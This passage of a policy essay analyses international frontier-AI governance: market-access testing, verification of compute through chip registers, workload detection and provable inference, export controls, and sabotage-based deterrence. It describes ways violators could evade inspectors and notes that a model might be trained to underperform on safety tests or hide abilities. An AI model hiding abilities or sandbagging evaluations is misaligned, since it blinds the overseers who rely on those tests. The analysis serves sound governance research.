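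Financial regulators have already asked for something similar. In a letter published on 31 August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey urged governments to make supporting the safe release of models a priority (FSB, 2026). PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports his warning that many governments lack effective procedures for this. Bailey's support matters because finance ministries often have more influence than technology ministries, and a bank that suffers an AI-assisted attack can cause others to fail.

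The main obstacle is the United States. It planned to ask the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs in 2026, to create no new bodies for governing AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). Britain takes over the chair next, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement. EU leaders also see an opening since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for pacing frontier AI in September (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She later said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. President Trump still decides American foreign policy, so a new Congress may make domestic rules more likely without bringing the United States into an international body.

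China has shown polite interest. Carney met President Xi on 17 November, and the next day proposed methods for monitoring AI and shared lessons from accidents. The Canadian account of the meeting includes no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

### Testing a joint market condition

If the EU, Japan and South Korea agreed to require frontier models to pass a test before being sold in their markets, this might slow the race, depending on how developers responded.

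A new model earns R a month for L months, until its successor replaces it. The EU, Japan and South Korea provide a share s of that revenue, and the test takes m months. If revenue were proportional to GDP, the EU would provide about 18% and Japan and South Korea together about 5%, so s would be 0.23. The last column uses m = 2, L = 12 and R = 100.

| The developer's response | Revenue lost | Example |
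|---|---|---|
| Wait for the test before releasing anywhere | m × R | 200 |
| Release elsewhere at once, and enter the three markets after the test | m × s × R | 46 |
| Stay out of the three markets | L × s × R | 276 |

The developer would choose the second response, so users in Europe, Japan and South Korea would get a tested model two months late, while the race continued at full speed everywhere else.

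The three governments could close this gap with a harsher rule, under which a model released anywhere before passing the test could never enter their markets. The developer would then have to choose between waiting everywhere and staying out. It would wait if

m < s × L.

With these numbers, the longest test a developer would accept from the EU, Japan and South Korea together is about 2.8 months. The EU alone could impose a test of about 2.2 months, so Japan and South Korea add only about 18 days, which is useful but would not decide the outcome. If developers replaced their models every six months, the limit for all three would fall to 1.4 months.

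A shared test matters more than the size of the market. If three governments each ran their own two-month test, one after another, developers would wait six months and would rather stay out of those markets. If the governments accepted one another's results, the wait would be two months. The testing network has begun the technical work for mutual recognition, but its members' laws do not yet provide for it.

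The formula doesn't account for competition. If customers switched to a competitor during the wait, each month of waiting might cost a developer two months' revenue, which would halve the longest acceptable test. The extra cost would disappear if every competitor waited too. But a Chinese developer that earned only 5% of its revenue in the three markets would wait no more than 18 days, and one that gave away its model's weights might not wait at all. The rule would then hold back American companies more than Chinese ones, which would give Washington a serious argument against it.

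Making developers wait for a government's approval would also require new laws. The AI Act requires them to test their models, but not to wait. South Korea would have to add a substantial penalty, and Japan would have to give up its voluntary approach. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, though it agreed on the Digital Omnibus in less than one.

### The objections to a coalition

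American retaliation could do far more damage than cutting off access to a model. In August 2025, President Trump threatened countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory with tariffs and limits on chip exports. That December, the US Trade Representative named Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions in response to EU rules. Tariffs on cars would hurt Germany, Japan and South Korea, and their carmakers would object to losing money over a dispute about AI. Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence, so they would probably leave the coalition first.

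Applying the same test to Mistral and to Chinese developers would weaken the charge of discrimination, though it might not prevent retaliation. The coalition might also find allies inside the United States. California already requires developers to report certain incidents, and it has worked with New York on a common definition of an incident, Tanner and colleagues report. Amodei, whose company would have to take the test, wants testing to be mandatory. An American law with similar requirements would remove most of the reason for a dispute.

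Dependence on American models may be the harder problem. June's export order showed how quickly the US government could cut off foreign users. French President Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. A coalition that closed its market to an untested model would cut off its own users, just as it feared the US government would, and its companies would have to compete with foreign companies that still had the model.

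Building an alternative is expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* reports that Meta alone plans to invest C$13 billion in one data centre in Alberta, while Canada's government has committed C$2 billion. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, hopes that countries in his position can avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) by forming a different coalition for each issue. Chinese open-weight models give these countries another option and some bargaining power with American suppliers. But a government that replaced American models with untested Chinese ones would gain independence by giving up the safety it was trying to protect.

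The members also want different things. France wants to protect Mistral and did not sign September's appeal. South Korea wants to become one of the world's leading AI powers, and its chipmakers profit from the race. India wants access and investment. Kazakhstan has signed the appeal, joined WAICO and joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals. It can easily support all three because none of them requires much yet. A rule that shut out a popular model would force governments like Kazakhstan's to choose between them.

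### Helping a US-China agreement work

The same governments could play a smaller but useful role by providing services that Washington and Beijing cannot easily provide for each other. Singapore could host a test where American and Chinese experts examine the same open-weight model and compare results. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and each would learn whether it could trust the other's methods. Singapore belongs to the American-backed testing network, so it might need to bring in a Chinese laboratory as an equal partner. China has shown some interest in shared testing. In July, a Chinese state research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks.

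The EU would be most useful for making sure that incidents do not stay secret. If a developer reported an escape to the AI Office within five days, European officials could warn other affected countries even if the escape did not meet the threshold for an American alert to Beijing. They would need the right to share basic facts without exposing trade secrets, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules would limit what they could pass on. Five days is too slow for an attack in progress, so the direct channel would handle emergencies.

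Countries that supply the chip industry could threaten to cut off those supplies, which is a stronger threat than restricting market access but hard to carry out. Every AI processor needs new memory, so a South Korean embargo would hurt Nvidia within months. It would also hurt SK Hynix, for which Nvidia is a leading customer, and help Micron, the American memory maker. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling its machines, but TSMC would keep using those it already has. ASML also makes a crucial part, the light source, in California, which gives the US government a way to retaliate. Pax Silica ties the supplier countries even more closely to Washington. Japan and South Korea were already members when the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June.

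Suppliers could instead offer information. Memory makers know how many units they ship for AI processors, TSMC knows how many processors it makes, and ASML knows where its machines are. If they all gave this information to an inspector whom both Washington and Beijing accepted, the inspector could compare the totals with the number of chips each country declared.

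## Verifying that the parties comply

To check an agreement on AI, governments may need to see the chips, the data centres that house them, the training runs, the models in use and the results of safety tests. For a limit on the number of chips, they need to see only the chips and data centres. The number of chips does not show what they are used for, so checking a rule on how developers use their models requires seeing nearly all five.

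In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assessed which agreements states could verify. They judge that states could already verify a project that pools chips and staff, because its members would see the work from inside. States cannot yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but probably could within a few years with a serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then. The study deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

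| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip, and where it should be | Smuggled chips, and those sold before the register began | Feasible now for new chips |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing | Needs chips with secure keys |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones | In use |
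| On-site inspection | Equipment at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Feasible once governments consent |
| Records of computation | Whether chips did the declared work | Work on machines outside the record | Prototypes |
| Outside evaluation | What a model can do | Abilities the model hides, and models nobody submits | In use, but not between rivals |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Projects that few people know about | Feasible now |
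| Hardware that enforces limits | Whether chips obeyed a rule | Older chips, and successful tampering | Design stage |

### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to register because few factories make them, but existing ones are harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the data centres of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project expected only 1.5% to stay hidden under Plan A.

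A location check tests whether a chip is at its registered location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check could detect a chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing, but not one moved across town. A thief who extracted the key could also send the signed reply from somewhere else.

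Scher and Thiergart thought in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that secure mechanisms of this kind were at least two years away. Until chips have them, inspectors would need to visit data centres and count the chips. Funding for the technology may come from efforts to enforce export controls before it comes from any treaty. *Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses location checks as a way to catch chip smugglers.

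Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

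Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre, unlike an office, draws power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and smelters. Inspectors also need the power company's cooperation, and a site with its own generators would not appear in the company's records.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but they cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret. Their 10-megawatt boundary comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

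Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites miss. If 200 people know about a secret site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, and the chance would be lower where a government imprisons informers, but they show why small projects are harder to detect, both through whistleblowers and by satellite.

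### Checking what declared chips do

MIRI's draft treaty would station inspectors permanently at declared data centres and switch off any chips whose use they could not verify. Scher and colleagues compare this to the arrangement at American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. But an inspector cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

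The electrical current a graphics processor draws can reveal whether it is training a model or running one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil placed around a cable to record 23.4 hours of current while a processor idled, trained a model or ran one. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to recordings of the permitted activities, idling and running a model, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which training was alternated with permitted work to disguise it, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

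At that false-alarm rate, 10,000 chips with one detector each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals before acting on them. The detector also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training.

Another method is to repeat some of the work. A network tap copies the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Inspectors choose a random part of the record, rerun the declared program on a computer they trust and compare the results. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A startup, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them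 and publishes the failures too. A rack holds only dozens of chips, so both projects are far from the scale of a frontier data centre.

In the review *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that pausing training today would probably require shutting down data centres. Inspectors and satellites can check that a data centre is shut down much more easily than they can check what its chips compute. Better verification tools would let data centres keep serving customers during a pause, which would make a treaty much less costly.

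### How quickly inspectors would catch a forbidden run

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as MIRI's draft does. A violator has 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. The run takes

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days.

Suppose the chips are in a declared data centre with no continuous monitoring. Inspectors arrive unannounced, on average every 30 days, and always recognise a forbidden run. The chance that they arrive before a run of D days ends is

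1 − e^(−D/30).

| Arrangement | Length of the run | Average wait for a visit | Chance of a visit before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips at one site | 29 days | 30 days | 62% |
| 10,000 chips at one site | 2.9 days | 30 days | 9% |
| 10,000 chips split between ten inspected sites | 2.9 days | 3 days | 62% |
| 1,000 chips at one site, with a year of better algorithms | 9.6 days | 30 days | 27% |

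The last row assumes that the required compute falls by two-thirds each year, the rate MIRI's draft cites, and that governments lower the limit to match. If they left the limit at 10²⁴, the run would be legal.

Splitting a training run between declared sites gives inspectors more chances to find it, but splitting it between secret sites makes it harder to find. Ten secret sites with 1,000 chips each would draw about one megawatt per site, too little for satellites to find them reliably. Together they could still finish the run in three days if the connections between them were fast enough.

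Tamper-proof records would let inspectors discover a prohibited training run after it had ended, but by then the violator would have the model. Continuous monitoring could detect the run early enough to stop it. If a detector as fast as Kimpson's worked on 10,000 chips, the chips would complete only about 0.001% of the run before the alarm.

A violator's lead depends on how long its secret site stays hidden. In 90 days, 10,000 chips there could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 31 times the limit. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed above, countries that obeyed the limit would need about three years to match the resulting model. With 1,000 chips, the violator would gain a lead of about one year. The lead could last longer if the agreement also banned research into better algorithms. Even if the site were closed, the violator could keep its lead if it had already copied the model elsewhere.

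The same 10,000 chips would need about four years to match the compute that Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4. The violator would therefore be ahead of any new model the others could train, but not necessarily the models they already had.

A higher limit on training compute is easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. It would take 10,000 chips almost eight years to reach 10²⁷, so inspectors could concentrate on much larger sites, which are harder to hide. But a higher limit would also let developers legally train more dangerous models.

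### Why internal deployment is the harder case

Training a frontier model takes many chips, but using it in a forbidden way may take only a few. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that stealing a powerful model may require tampering with just one device. They suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 chips as it leaves the factory. If someone has tampered with n chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is almost 100% for 10,000 chips, 63% for 1,000 and 1% for ten. This testing could therefore easily miss preparations for secret deployment, even if it would expose preparations for secret training.

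Public deployment is easier to check because inspectors can use the model as customers do. They also need to know that customers are getting the model that passed the safety tests. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for proving this mathematically. The provider first commits to a particular model, then proves that this model generated a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

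Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the proofs have a computing overhead of 70 to 95 times. Inspectors could reduce the overhead by demanding proofs for only a random sample of responses. One proof per 1,000 responses would add roughly 7% to 10% to the computation. If 1% of responses came from a different model, 300 random proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The provider would have to record all its responses before learning which ones the inspectors had chosen.

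No sample of public responses can reveal what a developer does with a model internally. A developer might declare a model that has passed its tests while using a newer one to write code for the next model. The electrical current may look the same for both, because both are doing a permitted kind of computation. Inspectors would need a complete record of the data going in and out, and a way to match it to a declared model.

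Even then, they would not know what the work was for, so it would be hard to enforce Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps to build its successors. Code for a customer's website differs from code for an AI experiment only in its content, so someone would have to read the code, which may contain the developer's most valuable ideas. Yet checks matter most here, because hidden progress weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

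Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. A model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training generating answers, just as it does when serving customers. A developer could generate those answers on chips declared for ordinary use and update the model's parameters elsewhere. An agreement that exempted ordinary use would need a way to track where the answers went.

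### Testing the models themselves

Outside evaluators can measure dangerous abilities directly, without inferring them from compute. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which wants outsiders to be able to confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly.

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more convincingly than they can show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test network, it clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the evaluators may have used poor methods or the developer may have trained it to underperform. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes protection against deliberate underperformance as a very difficult open problem. Inspectors could examine the training record for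 signs of it, but this would reveal far more about the developer's methods than a test score does.

Domestic law can produce some of the evidence needed to verify compliance. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check their claims. China would still have to decide whether to trust an American regulator's conclusions. A joint team could repeat some of the tests if both governments could agree on whom to admit.

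### Building the limits into hardware

Petrie and his co-authors propose adding flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, to AI chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, which would have access to all the data and instructions passing in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

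The guarantee processor could sign statements about the chip's work. By combining statements from thousands of chips, a developer could prove that a training run had stayed below 10²⁴ operations without revealing the exact number. The processor could also enforce a rule, for example by stopping a large run that lacked a valid licence, or by stopping the chip unless the owner installed an approved update every three months. Governments could use these updates to change the rule without replacing the chips.

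Enforcement would automatically stop a forbidden run, even if the violator was willing to accept punishment. It would also give whoever controlled the licences power over another country's economy. Petrie et al. suggest that changes to the rules could require the consent of several states. That would prevent one government from switching off its rival's chips, but a single refusal could also block an urgent change.

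Rivals would need to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors produced different results. A secret weakness in one processor would then not be enough to defeat the system. They think this design might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

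FlexHEGs do not yet exist as a complete system, although some leading chips have related security features. Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to have weaker security and simpler rules. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about adding new mechanisms to AI chips, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and new chips would take years to replace the old ones. They think engineers could build devices that sit elsewhere in the data centre within months, and that rivals could inspect these more easily.

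### Protecting secrets during inspections

An inspector who can copy a model's parameters can give a rival years of work in an afternoon. Governments also use AI for intelligence and military planning, and will not open that work to foreign inspectors. The evidence that would reassure a rival could therefore also help it, which Harack and his co-authors call the transparency-security tradeoff.

Their main solution is to let computers examine the secrets and report only a conclusion. It has four steps:

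1. While a program runs, verified hardware produces a short code from the model, data and instructions. Any change to them would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct them from it.
2. The developer gives inspectors the code and keeps the secrets.
3. Later, the developer sends the secrets, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard. Computers there check that they match the code.
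4. The computers run the inspectors' tests and release only the result. The developer does not see the tests, so it cannot prepare for them.

Some leading chips can already produce such codes through confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. New networking equipment could do the same for other chips, but Harack and his co-authors say its cost and difficulty at scale are unknown.

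The neutral data centre would be an exceptional target for spies, since it would handle both countries' most valuable secrets. Nobody has built one, and Harack and colleagues list planning one among the problems that need more research. Governments could also reduce the danger by delaying inspections until the secrets were less valuable. But in the example above, 10,000 chips could complete the forbidden run 31 times during a 90-day delay.

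Simpler precautions could help sooner. For example, governments could keep AI data centres away from weapons laboratories, so that inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing the laboratories. Researchers are also working on narrower forms of access. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can get reliable evidence without unrestricted access to a model, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

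### How nuclear inspection differs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's tools might suit AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and find radioactive traces on a cloth wiped across a wall. They also know roughly how much material matters, since the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb.

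The registers, seals and cameras used to monitor nuclear material would work fairly well for AI chips, which are also physical. They would not work for trained models, because someone can copy a model without removing anything from the original. The same chip can also switch from permitted to forbidden work within a day. As algorithms improve, less compute is needed to reach a given capability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

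Nuclear inspection was politically difficult despite these advantages. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the Soviet Union would accept three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, and continued testing underground. Governments might similarly begin by limiting only the largest data centres, and leave smaller sites and internal use until they have better tools for verification.

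The United States and the Soviet Union later developed some of those tools together. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and British researchers, discusses how to develop AI verification methods that the United States and China could both trust. A first joint experiment could use a single rack of chips and a model with no commercial value. One country's engineers would try to hide a training run, the other's would try to find it, and then they would swap roles.

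## Giving the parties reasons to keep an agreement

A government that expects to gain from a secret training run may start one even if inspectors are likely to find it, unless the penalty for being caught would outweigh the gain. Its partners can increase that penalty by withholding chips or threatening sabotage. They can also make staying in the agreement more attractive by promising not to exploit their own advantages and by sharing the benefits of AI.

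### American chip controls as they stand

Export controls are already the main way the United States puts pressure on Chinese AI. Since 2022 it has required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began judging applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Sellers had to show that the exports would not leave American customers short and that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in late November, though it is not Nvidia's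 best.

The United States has approved far more AI chips for sale to China than are known to have been delivered. Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The records date from May and mark the chips "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Most of each company's allowance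 had to stay outside mainland China.

The approved chips would make a large difference if they all arrived. ByteDance and a subsidiary have licences for 150,000 chips. If each chip performed like an H100, ByteDance could use as much compute in a little over three months as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Linked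 data centres count as one. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

A Chinese developer could still rent 750 H200s at one site without triggering the new control. With those chips, it could match Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2 Thinking in about five months, but would need more than 50 years to match Grok 4's.

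### Whether the controls make the race safer

Supporters argue that chip controls lengthen the American lead and so give American developers time to be careful. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes the democracies' large lead in compute to the controls and to American and allied innovation. In the same September essay that urged developers to slow down, Dario Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the policy.

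Critics reply that controls increase hostility and push China to make its own chips. Beijing called Amodei's essay a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A rival is less likely to accept a proposal for restraint when it comes with a plan to hold that rival back. Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns that restrictions could help Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, build a protected market (EconoTimes, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*). Huang has an interest in selling chips, but Chinese experts quoted by the state newspaper Global Times also expect American pressure to speed the shift to domestic chips (2026, *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*).

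China has bought few H200s. AsiaOne reports that Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. Even inferior chips bring in revenue that Chinese manufacturers can spend on better ones. Beijing's import licences suggest that it wants domestic production whether or not Washington relaxes its controls, so relaxing them now might not reverse the shift to Chinese chips.

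The model by Armstrong and his co-authors offers a way to weigh the two arguments against each other. The highest safety level a leader can sustain is its lead, as a fraction of the time full precautions would take, divided by the follower's enmity. Suppose the lead is six months, full precautions would take 12, and enmity is 0.8. The leader's safety level can then be 0.5/0.8, or 0.63. If controls lengthen the lead to eight months but raise enmity to 1, safety rises slightly to 0.67. If enmity had instead risen to 1 from 0.6, the same controls would have lowered safety from 0.83 to 0.67. In this model, controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, and nobody has measured either effect.

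### Trading chips for safety

The United States could offer to ease its controls if China committed to stronger AI safety measures. China's delegation to the 2024 talks in Geneva wanted the controls lifted, but Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Washington should reject any such "chips for safety" deal.

Singer gives little explicit argument for this, though his case for talks suggests one. He thinks both governments now take the most extreme risks seriously, and cites the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for them. An Anthropic co-founder found the lab's results similar to his company's. If China already wants to manage these risks for its own sake, the United States need not offer it incentives to do so. This argument works for sharing test methods, but less well for a training limit that would take away China's chance to catch up.

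A stronger objection is that a government could break its promise the day after the chips are delivered and still use them for years. Renting compute avoids this problem, because the owner of the data centre can cut off a tenant that breaks the agreement. The overseas data centres that Washington treats as a loophole would therefore suit a bargain better than exported chips. Chinese developers would be taking a risk, however, since the United States could also cut them off for unrelated reasons.

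The two sides would also have to agree on what China would get in return. China's weak demand for H200s suggests that it would want better chips or the machines to make them, which would shorten the American lead further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. The Treasury secretary also leads the AI talks with China, so he could in principle offer rental licences in return for inspections. But the United States excluded chip controls from the September talks, and the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

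### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

States might also keep an agreement because they fear that a rival would wreck their AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but the threat is mainly to data centres, not to cities. It would work as follows:

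1. A state concludes that a rival's AI project could give the rival lasting dominance or escape everyone's control.
2. It follows the project through spying.
3. If the project becomes too threatening, it sabotages it covertly, for example by having hackers or insiders corrupt the training run.
4. If that fails, it openly attacks the data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and then perhaps with missiles.
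5. Because every state expects this response, none makes a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

Detection is one weakness of the scheme. Satellites can find a huge data centre, but they cannot see a better algorithm or a model that a developer uses only internally. Spies can also raise false alarms. Suppose they recognise 80% of bids for dominance but mistake 10% of ordinary projects for such bids, and that one large project in 20 is a real bid. Only about 30% of their alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit an ordinary project.

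A defender of the scheme could reply that deterrence does not require certain detection. A government might abandon a bid if it thought it had even a 30% chance of losing its data centres. This reply addresses the worry about missed bids but not false alarms.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is a single, recognisable event, whereas AI capabilities grow gradually, and each step may look too small to justify war. One possible trigger is AI improving itself with little human involvement, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. But companies already use AI to build its successors, so rivals would have to agree on how little human involvement would justify an attack.

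Escalation may be the most serious problem. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its data centres and hurry, and a missile strike on its territory could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. The scheme's supporters can point out that a state would begin with covert sabotage, which both governments could choose to ignore. But covert sabotage may only delay a project. A developer set back three weeks by hackers can repair the damage and continue.

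*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors think a preventive attack is very likely, while a group led by Burdette thinks it is very unlikely. If Burdette's group is right, war over AI is less likely, but the threat of an attack is also a weaker deterrent.

An agreement would make deterrence safer, because a government could respond to a confirmed breach of a stated limit instead of guessing at its rival's intentions. The government could also begin with sanctions and reserve sabotage for a violator that refused to stop.

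### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

A leader could instead try to remove its rivals' reason to attack. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting superiority in every form of power. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared one might still start a war to prevent it.

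In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to fight a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gets the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from exploiting its advantage and lose 30 in reputation by breaking a public promise not to. It would break the promise and be 70 better off. It would keep the promise only if it stood to lose at least 100 by breaking it.

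Money spent in advance is no better as a signal. An aggressive leader that has already spent 30 ends up with 70 if it exploits the advantage and −30 if it does not, so the expense doesn't change its choice. Because it would gladly pay to avoid a war in the meantime, the rival learns nothing from the payment.

AI makes it harder to give countries lasting reasons to keep an agreement. A penalty that is large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. An election might also replace a restrained president with an aggressive one, or the same president might become more aggressive once dominance was within reach.

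Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that the leader recovers if it keeps its word. For example, the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and if the United States were powerful enough, it might try to take them back by force. But it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

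A state's promise not to attack would be strongest if the state made an attack impossible, for instance by building AI models that always refuse to help with one. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need proof that any secret models had the same restriction, and that each model would pass it on to its successors. Even then, the United States could turn discoveries from ordinary research into weapons. A technique for making a model's behaviour permanent would also be dangerous, because someone could use it to lock in bad goals.

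Some weaker measures would be possible sooner. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's limits on Claude suggests the US government might resist this.

Congress could demand more say over first strikes, but it would need to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A sudden attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by making rivals think the weapons were nearly ready.

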